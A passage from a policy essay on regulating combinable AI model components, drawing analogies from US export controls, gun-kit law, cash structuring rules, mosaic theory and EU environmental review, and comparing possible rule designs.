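The "specially designed" test in US export rules concerns why someone made a part. It covers many parts made for use in or with a controlled product, but exempts ordinary fasteners, parts equivalent to those in uncontrolled products, and parts developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products. Without these exemptions, an ordinary bolt could need a licence because it also fits a missile. A company that claims it developed a part for both kinds of product generally needs documents from the time of development to prove it.

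The "specially designed" test could easily restrict the wrong model component. A connector trained to join one encoder to one language model has no other use, so it would meet the test if the combined model were controlled. The encoder CLIP would probably be exempt, because many uncontrolled systems use it. But a builder with eight chips can train a new connector in hours, while a good encoder is much harder to replace.

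The test is more useful against deliberate splitting, such as a family of adapters trained to work together, because the developer would probably have records of the plan. It would be much less useful when independent groups publish parts that happen to work together.

### Splitting an order

Under License Exception LVS, US rules let exporters ship some low-value goods without applying for a licence. *Part 740* of the US export regulations, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets the conditions. Each entry on the control list has its own dollar limit per order. An exporter may not split a larger order to get under the limit, and exporter and customer may not adjust their orders to fit it.

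An annual cap limits the total even when every order is legitimate. In one calendar year, an exporter can send the same customer goods worth no more than 12 times the limit for an entry, however many intermediaries handle them. With a limit of $5,000, an exporter could fill one genuine $5,000 order a month, for a total of $60,000. Splitting a single $12,000 order into three of $4,000 would be illegal, although the total is much smaller. The ban on splitting depends on the parties' intent, while the cap only requires adding up the shipments. A release rule would need something like both, because components can accumulate without anyone planning it.

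However, the limits apply separately to each entry on the list. The regulation gives the example of an $8,000 order with $3,500 of goods from one entry and $4,500 from another, where each entry has a $5,000 limit. The exporter can ship the whole order without a licence, whether or not the two kinds of goods work together.

Applied directly to AI, this method would add up the wrong things. Ten image encoders would count towards one limit, though a builder with one good encoder gains little from nine more. An encoder and a language model would count towards separate limits, even though together they can do something neither can do alone.

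### When a kit counts as a gun

Kits raise the question of when a set of parts counts as the finished product. The US Supreme Court addressed this question for guns in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to hold licences, keep records and run background checks, and manufacturers to add serial numbers. The Act covers any weapon that fires, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire. It also covers a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, even when sold separately.

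Some companies sold kits for building guns at home and argued that the Gun Control Act didn't cover them. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that covered kits and unfinished frames if buyers could readily complete them. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, claiming that the Act could never apply to such products.

The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Its main example was a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which contained everything needed for a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools and instructions from YouTube.

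Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, argued that people often use the name of a manufactured object before it is finished, as when someone buys a table from IKEA that still needs assembly. To interpret "readily", he looked to the Act's express treatment of starter guns as weapons. A person without special knowledge can convert a starter gun to fire bullets in less than an hour. Completing the kit took no more time, skill or equipment, so the kit also counted as a weapon.

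The majority left open how far this reasoning goes. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. A kit that lacks important parts, or needs special tools and a lot of work, may fall outside the Act. The plaintiffs had argued only that the Act covers no kits at all, so the Supreme Court didn't have to decide exactly which kits it covers. ATF conceded that the definition of a weapon doesn't let it regulate triggers, barrels, stocks or magazines sold alone.

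Other federal definitions cover parts more explicitly. The definition of a "destructive device" includes any combination of parts from which someone could readily assemble one. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought it mattered that Congress mentioned conversion when defining a weapon but not when covering frames and receivers. A legislature that wants to regulate combinations of AI components would avoid this kind of dispute by saying so in the statute.

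ATF's rule is also more specific than the Act about what makes assembly easy. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) lists factors including expertise, equipment, expense and the ease of getting missing parts. ATF can also consider templates, tools, instructions and marketing the seller provides.

These factors play much the same role as the fixed training budget in C(S), the capability of the best system a builder could make from a set of parts. If a publisher posted an encoder, a language model and a trained connector with a script for joining them, it would be reasonable to treat the release as one model. A set without the connector is harder to classify. Training a connector takes little compute compared with training a language model, but far more work than assembling the pistol. AI law has no benchmark like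 the starter gun for deciding how much work is too much.

Rules on kits are also hard to apply to AI because a kit normally comes from one seller, whose purpose is usually obvious, while a builder can collect AI components from publishers who have never heard of one another. Gun law partly deals with the problem of separate sellers by regulating the frame wherever it is sold, since nearly every gun needs one. The closest equivalent in AI is the base model, and many capable ones are already public.

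Controlling one essential part also works less well once people can make it themselves. In 1968, the equipment needed to make a gun was too expensive for most individuals, but 3D printing and reinforced plastics have changed that. Controls on encoders or base models would similarly become less effective as training became cheaper.

### Many small chips in place of a large one

Under the initial US controls on AI chips, buyers could combine many permitted chips to match a smaller number of restricted ones. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a "performance density" threshold, which it said would stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", according to Export Compliance Daily. Officials also expected the threshold to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules.

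The earlier rules considered a chip's interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. This measured fairly directly how well chips work together, but Nvidia could still sell a powerful chip with slower connections. The 2023 revision dropped the measure, the National Law Review reports.

A chip's total processing performance combines its speed with the precision of its calculations. Its performance density is that figure divided by the area of its processing silicon in square millimetres. The table applies the thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to five invented data-centre chips.

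| Chip | Total performance | Area (mm²) | Density | Treatment in the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4,800 | 800 | 6.0 | Strictest controls |
| Half of the large chip | 2,400 | 400 | 6.0 | Strictest controls |
| Same performance, twice the area | 2,400 | 800 | 3.0 | Lighter controls |
| Same performance, four times the area | 2,400 | 1,600 | 1.5 | Not covered |
| Very small | 1,500 | 250 | 6.0 | Not covered |

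Cutting the large chip in half also halves its performance, so a rule based only on total performance might not cover the halves. But the density stays at 6, so both halves remain under the strictest controls. A manufacturer can avoid the density threshold by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but a data centre built from such chips would probably be bulkier and more expensive.

Performance density doesn't prevent every combination. Chips with a total performance below 1,600 are exempt at any density, and four of the very small chips would together reach 6,000. The measure was chosen with combinations in mind, but it still tests one chip at a time. The bureau therefore doesn't have to test groups of chips, though the measure can't limit how many exempt chips a buyer collects.

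A few AI measures, such as training compute per weight, also stay the same when someone divides a model. Cutting a file in half halves both the number of weights and the compute used to train them. But a tiny model trained on a trillion tokens would have about the same figure as a huge one trained on the same text, so a rule based on this measure would need an exemption for small models. That exemption would let through most adapters and connectors. Performance is also easier to add up for chips than for models, because a second identical chip roughly doubles the total while a second identical model adds almost nothing.

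The density threshold remained part of the US chip rules after 2023. The December 2025 text of *Part 740* requires an exporter who uses the notification procedure for certain chips to report the chips' performance density. If the chips are for a computing cluster, the exporter must also report the combined performance of all the chips in the finished cluster. This total is a direct measure of the combination, and the exporter can report it because the project and its number of chips are known.

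In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on licences for China and Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for chips such as Nvidia's H200. To qualify, a chip must have a total performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The revision didn't change the list entry that contains the density thresholds, so density still helps determine which chips need a licence, but it isn't one of the limits for case-by-case review.

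The new policy also caps an exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. This restricts how much computing power can accumulate abroad, even if each sale is acceptable on its own. An independent laboratory also has to test samples before export.

### Licensing files that anyone can copy

All these licensing rules depend on knowing who is sending what to whom. License Exception LVS requires an order with agreed quantities and prices, and the notification procedure for chips requires a written purchase order. The Bureau of Industry and Security can stop a shipment and, if it is already on its way, order its return or have it unloaded at any port of call.

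Someone who posts model weights on a public website doesn't know who will download them, and each recipient can make unlimited copies. An annual cap would therefore be pointless, and so would the power to order a shipment's return.

US export rules also generally exclude published information and software. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that this exclusion applied to its rules on what help Americans could give foreign chip projects. Weights that anyone can download without restriction would very probably qualify as published.

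The United States came closest to a licensing system for weights with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most heavily trained closed models, but it exempted published weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. The Commerce Department later announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The rule's list entry for model weights, 4E091, still appeared in *Part 740* that December.

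Licensing suits restricted releases much better. *Part 740* allows exports of some controlled software to many countries if the recipient first promises in writing not to pass it on to certain other countries. A developer could ask for similar promises from the credentialed researchers whom Özcan and colleagues would allow to download risky models. The developer could then hold a researcher responsible for breaking the promise, although one leak would still make the weights public.

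A regulator's decision on whether to allow open publication of a component is useful only before the first upload. A trustworthy customer or a small order can justify an export licence, but neither reason applies when anyone can download the file. The regulator would have to assume that some recipients are hostile and already have every other public component.

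## Legal rules against splitting and for judging items together

Like export officials, banks, courts and other authorities have to decide when several small items amount to one large one. Banks add up cash deposits, and governments classify collections of individually harmless facts. American courts disagree about when lawful observation adds up to a search, and European authorities must consider the combined effects of neighbouring building or forestry projects. Nobody designed these rules for AI, but a combination rule would have to settle many of the same questions.

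### Two deposits of $6,000

US banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. The report gives investigators a record of the transaction but doesn't stop it. A customer with $12,000 might try to avoid the report by making two deposits of $6,000. *Aggregation*, a rule in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

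The bank has to include all its domestic branches. According to the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, it also has to treat weekend deposits as received on the next business day. Deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday would therefore trigger a report.

A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to split a transaction to evade the reporting requirement. An attempt is also a crime, so a customer can be guilty even if the bank notices and files the report anyway.

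| How the $12,000 arrives | Must a bank add the deposits? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Two branches of one bank, same day | Yes, if it knows they are for one person | Only if the purpose was to evade the report |
| One bank, Monday and Tuesday | No | Only if the purpose was to evade the report |
| Two banks, same day | No | Only if the purpose was to evade the report |
| Two unconnected people, one bank, same day | No | No |

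Related rules use different tests. Under the rule as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, a casino counts as knowing what its employees learn at work, including from its books and logs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) groups cash payments to businesses other than banks, such as car dealers, by what they are for, so instalments on one purchase, or on two related purchases, are counted together.

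Companies with a common owner are harder to classify. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) supplements an earlier ruling about a man who owned three companies and regularly paid the expenses of some from the account of another. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, but expects a bank to add up their cash if it finds that they don't operate independently.

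### Ratzlaf and the proof of intent

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a blackjack debt of $160,000 at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. He admitted doing this to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him of structuring.

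At the time, the criminal penalty applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that prosecutors therefore had to prove both that Ratzlaf meant to avoid the reports and that he knew structuring was illegal. It reversed the judgment against him.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that people often split transactions for innocent or at least lawful reasons. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit or thinks reports of large deposits would attract burglars. An 1862 law taxed checks of $20 or more, and the Supreme Court had accepted that someone could lawfully pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks. Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, so they can hardly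 complain that they had no warning. Nearly every appeals court had taken the same view, and the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring* describes their decisions as uniform until one court disagreed in 1993.

Congress sided with Blackmun within the year by giving structuring its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". The clause in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* allows up to five years in prison, or ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

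Automatic addition requires no proof of motive, but it applies only within one bank and one business day. The structuring offence also covers splitting across banks and days, provided that purpose is proved. This division seems sensible because an honest customer loses very little when the bank adds up their deposits and files a form, whereas a conviction can mean years in prison.

The rule on carrying cash across the US border combines both methods. As reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1010*, it requires a report when a traveller carries more than $10,000 in one calendar day, or on "one or more days" if the traveller split the money to evade reporting. Someone who takes $6,000 abroad on Monday and another $6,000 on Tuesday has to report it only if they made two trips to avoid reporting.

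### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009, sets rules for classifying US government information. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

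Suppose one document lists fuel deliveries to an airfield, another lists the days when its pilots can't take leave, and a third gives the range of its aircraft. Each might be harmless alone, but together they could reveal the date and target of a mission. In the notation for model components, each document is below the threshold T and the set is above it. The word "additional" in the order means the official can consider only what is gained by joining the items.

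Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory, because a single tile reveals little until it is seen with the others. Agencies have also used it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. In 2003, a federal appeals court let the government withhold the names of people it had detained while investigating the attacks of September 2001, partly because terrorists might learn from a full list how the investigation was going.

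David Pozen criticised this use of the theory in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that adversaries can learn something important by combining small facts, but objected that courts can hardly test an agency's claim that a particular fact would help an adversary do this. The judge doesn't know which other facts the adversary has, and the agency may say that explaining would reveal the secret. Almost any fact could reveal something when combined with others, so the theory has no obvious limit. Pozen wanted judges to scrutinise these claims more closely instead of deferring to the agencies.

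A claim about model components is easier to test if the regulator names them, because someone can then attach an adapter to a particular base model and measure the result. But if the regulator objects that the adapter might be dangerous with some unnamed or future model, Pozen's criticism applies in full. The regulator may also have tested a dangerous pair but be unwilling to name it, because that would tell everyone which two files to download. The publisher would then be in much the same position as someone whose request for records an agency has refused for secret reasons.

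### How much observation makes a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. Courts traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately, so if following a car on a public road one day wasn't a search, following it again the next day wasn't either. Under the mosaic theory, many such steps can together amount to a search even if none of them does alone.

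A federal appeals court adopted this theory in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), borrowing the image of a mosaic from the national-security cases. Police had used a GPS device to track Antoine Jones's car for four weeks. The court reasoned that a stranger might see any one of his trips but would never see all of them, and that a month of trips reveals habits that one trip doesn't.

The Supreme Court ruled for Jones in 2012, but mainly because the police had physically trespassed on his car. In separate opinions, five justices accepted that long-term tracking could invade privacy even on public roads. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court went further and held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

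The law professor Orin Kerr warned in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts would struggle to apply a rule that judged steps of police surveillance together. They would have to decide how long the police could watch someone before a search began, and whether a pause restarted the clock. They would also have to decide whether to count a week of GPS tracking together with a week of camera footage, or one agency's surveillance together with another's. Kerr preferred to keep judging each step separately.

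Kerr's objection about duration has reasonable replies. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the Jones case that four weeks was clearly too long, so the Court didn't need to set an exact limit, and that officers who were unsure could get a warrant. Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, proposed statutes with fixed limits, including stricter requirements once targeted surveillance exceeded 48 hours in total. Counting total hours prevents officers from restarting the clock by taking a break. But neither reply settles which methods and agencies to group together. That is the harder part of Kerr's objection and the closest to the problem of separate publishers.

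### Decisions in 2026

The Supreme Court avoided the problem of duration in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had Google identify phones that were within 150 metres at the time. The search eventually produced three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected any minimum period for a phone's location records. She asked what would happen if the limit were six hours and an officer requested data from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. The officer would get 12 of 12.5 hours without exceeding the limit. She also asked whether concurrent federal and state investigations would each get their own allowance. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but reasoned from property rights. Alito, in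 dissent, defended the seven-day line from Carpenter.

The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, suggests that the decision may be the practical end of the mosaic theory. This seems right for phone-location records, because there is no need to add up requests if each one is already a search. But Kagan still relied on what the police could learn from the whole database. She thought a two-hour request was intrusive partly because officers could pick those hours from a record of nearly everywhere a person had been. She was therefore concerned with what the police could assemble, much as C(S) measures the best system someone could build from public parts, even if nobody has built it.

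A regulator could copy the Court's solution and review every artifact, however small, which would remove any benefit from splitting. But police seek warrants in particular investigations, whereas people publish adapters and fine-tunes in enormous numbers. Most of these add almost nothing, so reviewing them all would be a poor use of a regulator's time.

The problem of adding up observations remains unresolved for cameras on public roads. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), drivers challenged a Virginia city's widespread use of cameras that read licence plates. Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk's License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026) reports that the judge ruled for the city in January because the cameras didn't capture the whole of the drivers' movements, though he thought such systems might violate the Constitution "someday". The drivers appealed, and the Policing Project's *Amicus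 Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) supported them in April.

The Supreme Court decided Chatrie after that ruling, but the decision doesn't clearly settle the appeal because the Court distinguished phone records from surveillance confined to public roads. If "someday" arrives in Norfolk, it will probably be hard to say which camera caused it, and a series of small model releases creates the same difficulty.

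### Neighbouring forests and bogs

EU law requires an environmental assessment before authorities approve a project that is likely to have significant effects. For many kinds of project, governments can set thresholds below which developers don't need an assessment. Ireland based some of its thresholds on size alone, and the European Commission took Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice.

In 1999, the Court ruled against Ireland in *Commission v Ireland* (case C-392/96) for two reasons, both relevant to components. First, size alone was a poor test because even a small project can seriously damage a fragile place. Second, the thresholds ignored the combined effect of several projects. Irish rules did add up neighbouring land that the same applicant had planted with trees over three years, but different developers could each stay below the limit of 70 hectares. Three developers could plant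 60 hectares each, side by side, and cover 180 hectares without an assessment. Peat extraction had a threshold of 50 hectares, and Ireland didn't dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, although extraction was steadily destroying its bogs.

The Court held that thresholds must not exempt all projects of one kind from assessment if those projects are likely to have significant effects together. The Commission didn't have to show that the developers had coordinated or meant to avoid the rules. In *Ecologistas en Acción* (2008), a case about a Madrid ring road that the city had divided into separate projects, the Court repeated that splitting a project must not defeat the purpose of the law. The current directive requires authorities to consider a project's effects together with those of other existing or approved projects.

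The last developer to apply may have to assess a small plantation because of what the neighbours have already done. But counting the projects together usually leads to an assessment, after which the authority can still approve the plantation. As with cash reports, the law can apply regardless of intent because the immediate consequence is fairly mild.

### Five questions about the four areas of law

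| | Cash deposits | Classified compilations | Police surveillance | EU environmental review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Dollars | Facts and what they reveal together | Records of a person's movements | Effects on the environment |
| Time window | One business day for reports; no fixed limit for structuring | None | Seven days in Carpenter; no minimum for phone locations after Chatrie | No fixed limit |
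| Whose acts are joined | Those by or for one person | Those of anyone whose facts are in the compilation | Unsettled for separate agencies | Those of separate developers |
| Knowledge required | The bank must know of the link; a structurer must intend to evade | The official must be able to identify the harm | None | None |
| Who can see the whole | The bank, within its own branches | The agency | The police, or a company that holds the records | The authority that approves projects |

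Cash reporting is the easiest of the four to apply, mainly because dollars add up and the bank already has the records. It is also the least like model reassembly, because capability doesn't add up. Counting training compute or weights instead would repeat Ireland's mistake of judging by size. Even a tiny connector can matter a lot if the encoder and language model it fits are public. The components already public affect how much a new one matters, roughly as location affects how much a peat project matters. Environmental effects are therefore a better guide than dollars for choosing the unit, though they are much harder to measure. The cash rule for car dealers is also useful because it groups payments by purpose. A regulator could similarly group an encoder with a language model because they work together.

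Counting releases together only if they fall within a day, or even a year, of each other would make little sense for published weights, because a builder can join files from 2023 and 2026 as easily as two from the same day. If the regulator stopped counting old releases, a publisher could avoid the rule by waiting. Environmental law handles this better by including projects that already exist. Timing is still useful as evidence of a plan, because compatible files from one publisher in the same week are more suspicious than files released years apart.

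Whether a rule can deal with accumulation depends on whose acts it counts together. A rule modelled on cash reporting would count together releases by or for one publisher. It would catch a laboratory that posted parts of a model under several names, and FinCEN's approach to companies with a common owner suggests how to link those names. It would miss parts from publishers who had never communicated. Of the four areas of law, EU environmental review most clearly counts the acts of strangers together, and it examines the newest project without treating its developer as guilty of anything.

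What a regulator must prove about a publisher's knowledge or intent should probably depend on the consequence for the publisher. A duty to test a component with other public models could apply without proof of intent, as a bank's duty to report does. Punishing someone for splitting a release is more like a structuring case, and the regulator should have to prove a purpose to evade. Publishers have good reasons to release parts separately, such as letting users update one without downloading the rest, just as a shopkeeper may have good reasons for making small deposits. Files designed to fit together could be evidence of a purpose to evade, but they could also come from an open project like FlexOlmo. The legislature should also say exactly what the publisher must have known. In Ratzlaf's case, the Supreme Court divided over one word in the penalty clause, and Congress had to amend the law.

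Published model components are easier to find than all of a person's cash deposits, because banks normally can't see each other's accounts, while anyone can browse files from thousands of unrelated publishers on Hugging Face. A regulator would still miss private files, copies on obscure sites and partner models that a developer hasn't released yet. The larger difficulty is assessing what the components can do together. A bank clerk can add two deposits of $6,000 at once, but a regulator has to join an encoder to a language model, and perhaps train a connector, before learning what the combination can do.

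## What a rule on combinations could require

A regulator can't test every combination of public components, so a rule has to specify which to test, when, and who pays. Five designs seem workable. Some have advocates in print, and others adapt rules from fields outside AI.

| Design | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled-model rule | Whoever publishes the combined model | Its publication | Tests of the finished model |
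| Same-publisher rule | The developer of the parts | A release that works with the developer's earlier ones | Tests of the parts together, and design records |
| Partner-test rule | The publisher of a component | A plan to publish it | Scores with a fixed set of public partners, compared with the partners' scores alone |
| Stock review | A public body | A date in the calendar | The best system its engineers can build from public parts on a fixed budget |
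| Base-model rule | The developer of a broadly trained model | A plan to publish it | Tests of the model with the parts users are likely to add |

### Judging the assembled model

The assembled-model rule is closest to current law, since the EU already counts the compute behind merged weights. An artifact-by-artifact rule would have the same effect if it treated every uploaded merge as a new artifact. No prediction is needed, because the combined model already exists and a tester can run it.

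Defining what counts as a new model is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that developers constantly fine-tune, combine and add software to existing models. Requiring a disclosure after every small change would be unworkable, while a looser definition could miss the changes that matter.

The more serious weakness is that the rule applies only once someone uploads the combined model. By then the parts are already public, and anyone can repeat a simple merge. The rule also never applies to a person who assembles the model privately.

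### Adding up one publisher's releases

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models, so the law wouldn't need to define where one model ends and the next begins. Their illustrative threshold would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on broadly capable AI. Such a developer might have to report regularly on new capabilities in any of its models or systems. Between regular reports, it might also have to disclose major decisions, such as integrating a model into a new system.

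They don't propose adding up a company's open releases, but a regulator could use the same framework to do it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, come closer to addition. They would count fine-tuning towards a US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then fine-tunes it four times, using 5% of that amount each time. No single round counts, but the four together do, and the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶. (President Trump rescinded the order containing that threshold in January 2025.)

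Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15% because about 14.4% more training compute lowers a language model's prediction error by 2%, a large enough drop to distinguish from noise. That reasoning works for further training but not for joining parts, since attaching LLaVA-1.5's encoder took well under 1% of the compute needed to train a language model of its size. A same-publisher rule would therefore have to require testing the parts together as well as adding up their compute.

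A developer might try to avoid the trigger by splitting into several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a split would be obvious. This is persuasive for billion-dollar developers, but a small laboratory can publish an important encoder without coming near the trigger. They acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

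### Testing with standard partners before release

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* already advises evaluators to consider the other models a system might interact with. A rule could extend that advice by requiring publishers to test each component with a fixed set of partners while they can still change course. Publishers would also know when they had complied. If the rule named ten partners, testing those ten would be enough, even if an eleventh later proved dangerous.

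*When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026), which compares ways of merging on six models, provides further evidence for using several merging methods and large partners. Its own method succeeded most often on four of the models, but a direct search did better on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and TIES did better on OLMo 3, each by about 2 percentage points. Model size mattered much more, as the success rate of the paper's method rose from 25.7% on the smallest of four Qwen models to 59.0% on the largest.

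In the United States, a testing duty could also raise free-speech questions. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. A duty to test and report would presumably be easier to defend than a licensing requirement.

### Reviewing everything already public

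The stock review borrows from EU environmental law, under which authorities count existing projects when they assess a new one. The most similar AI rules call for reviews of legal definitions, not of the models themselves. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, and the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds. The organisation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop a capability-based definition that can change over time.

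This design should meet little resistance. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary against restricting open models, calls for governments to monitor trends and identify emerging risks.

A review can't withdraw published files, so its value depends on what the regulator does next. Suppose two of the 3-point releases from the earlier example come out each year. By the first annual review, the best public system has risen from 60 to 66, 4 points below the threshold. The regulator could then tighten the partner tests for the following year and warn the people who would have to defend against misuse. If the regulator does nothing, the best system reaches 72 by the second review, 2 points above the threshold.

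### Controlling the base model

The base-model rule resembles the missile regime's list of major subsystems. It would restrict the part that supplies most of a system's breadth and leave adapters, connectors and most encoders unrestricted. *Model Merging* (2026) supports this focus. It reports that people now mostly merge variants of a common base, such as versions for code, reasoning or other languages, so one decision about the base affects many later combinations.

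Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on these models work only at the right chokepoints. A base model that its developer hasn't yet published is an obvious candidate.

Some developers are already withholding or limiting such models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. By then, China's Ministry of Commerce had drafted a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and the draft could also restrict "world-leading" language models abroad. Tencent instead reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Someone might restore such abilities by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another, so a regulator should test it with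 likely additions.

This design is limited by the capable base models that are already public. It needs a clause that treats narrow fine-tunes of a withheld base model as the base itself, since they may retain much of its general ability. It would also miss a specialised tool, such as a protein-design model, that becomes dangerous when someone connects it to a permitted general model.

### The designs in four cases

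Suppose that in each of the following cases every original part is below the release threshold and the finished system is above it:

- **Split release:** one laboratory publishes an encoder on Monday, a connector on Wednesday and a language model on Friday.
- **Stranger's merge:** someone downloads two fine-tunes, merges them and uploads the result.
- **Accumulation:** unrelated publishers release parts over two years until the best combination crosses the threshold.
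- **Distillation:** a builder trains a student on several narrow teachers and publishes it.

| Design | Split release | Stranger's merge | Accumulation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled-model rule | Missed unless someone posts the whole | Covered on upload | Missed until someone posts a whole | Covered on upload |
| Same-publisher rule | Covered by Friday | Missed | Missed | Covered only if one developer made the teachers |
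| Partner-test rule | Covered on Friday if the set includes the laboratory's own parts | Covered early if a partner resembles the other fine-tune | Large additions covered, small ones missed | Teachers mostly missed |
| Stock review | Found afterwards | Found afterwards | Possibly found in time | Found afterwards if reviewers try distillation |
| Base-model rule | Covered if the language model is broad enough | Depends on whether the base was released | Missed if the bases are already public | Depends on the student's base |

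In the split release, the laboratory could release the connector last. Withholding the connector would then achieve little, because it is easy to replace. A same-publisher rule should therefore require the laboratory to disclose its plan before Monday, while the regulator can still choose which part to hold back.

The stranger's merge is a realistic worry. *Model Merging* describes combining a mathematics model with versions of Mistral-7B trained for particular languages. The merged models solved school mathematics problems in Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese, and were 10–20% more accurate than either source model. A partner test on one of the language models would have revealed this if the set of partners had included a mathematics model. This skill is harmless, but a dangerous one could arise from a merge in the same way without either original publisher intending it.

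Distillation is hard to cover with a rule that counts compute. Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies. The first would give a student model the duties of a regulated model whenever its teacher exceeds the compute threshold, but this would have no effect here if all the teachers were small. The second would make the threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which in the EU would mean 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cover many students with small teachers, but it would also cover a large model that had learned almost nothing from its teacher.

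The tenfold figure comes partly from students up to ten times smaller than one stronger teacher, so it may not apply when there are several narrow teachers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count the teachers but leave out open resources, so a builder who used only published teachers would presumably have nothing extra to count. In this case, testing the student directly is more reliable than any of these calculations.

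### How developers might respond

Rules on openness also affect what developers choose to publish. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a game between a generalist, which owns a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which fine-tunes it. The generalist chooses an openness level ω, from nearly 0 for a closed model to 1 for a fully open one, and pays a penalty p if ω is below a threshold θ. This θ is how open a model must be to qualify for open-source exemptions, so it differs from the capability threshold in a release tier.

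The specialist raises the model's performance from α₀ to

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

where δ sets the generalist's share of the revenue and c is the cost of running the model. If δ is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the specialist adds 0.19 at half openness and 0.50 at full openness. More open models therefore attract more fine-tuning.

The generalist keeps its model closed if

p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

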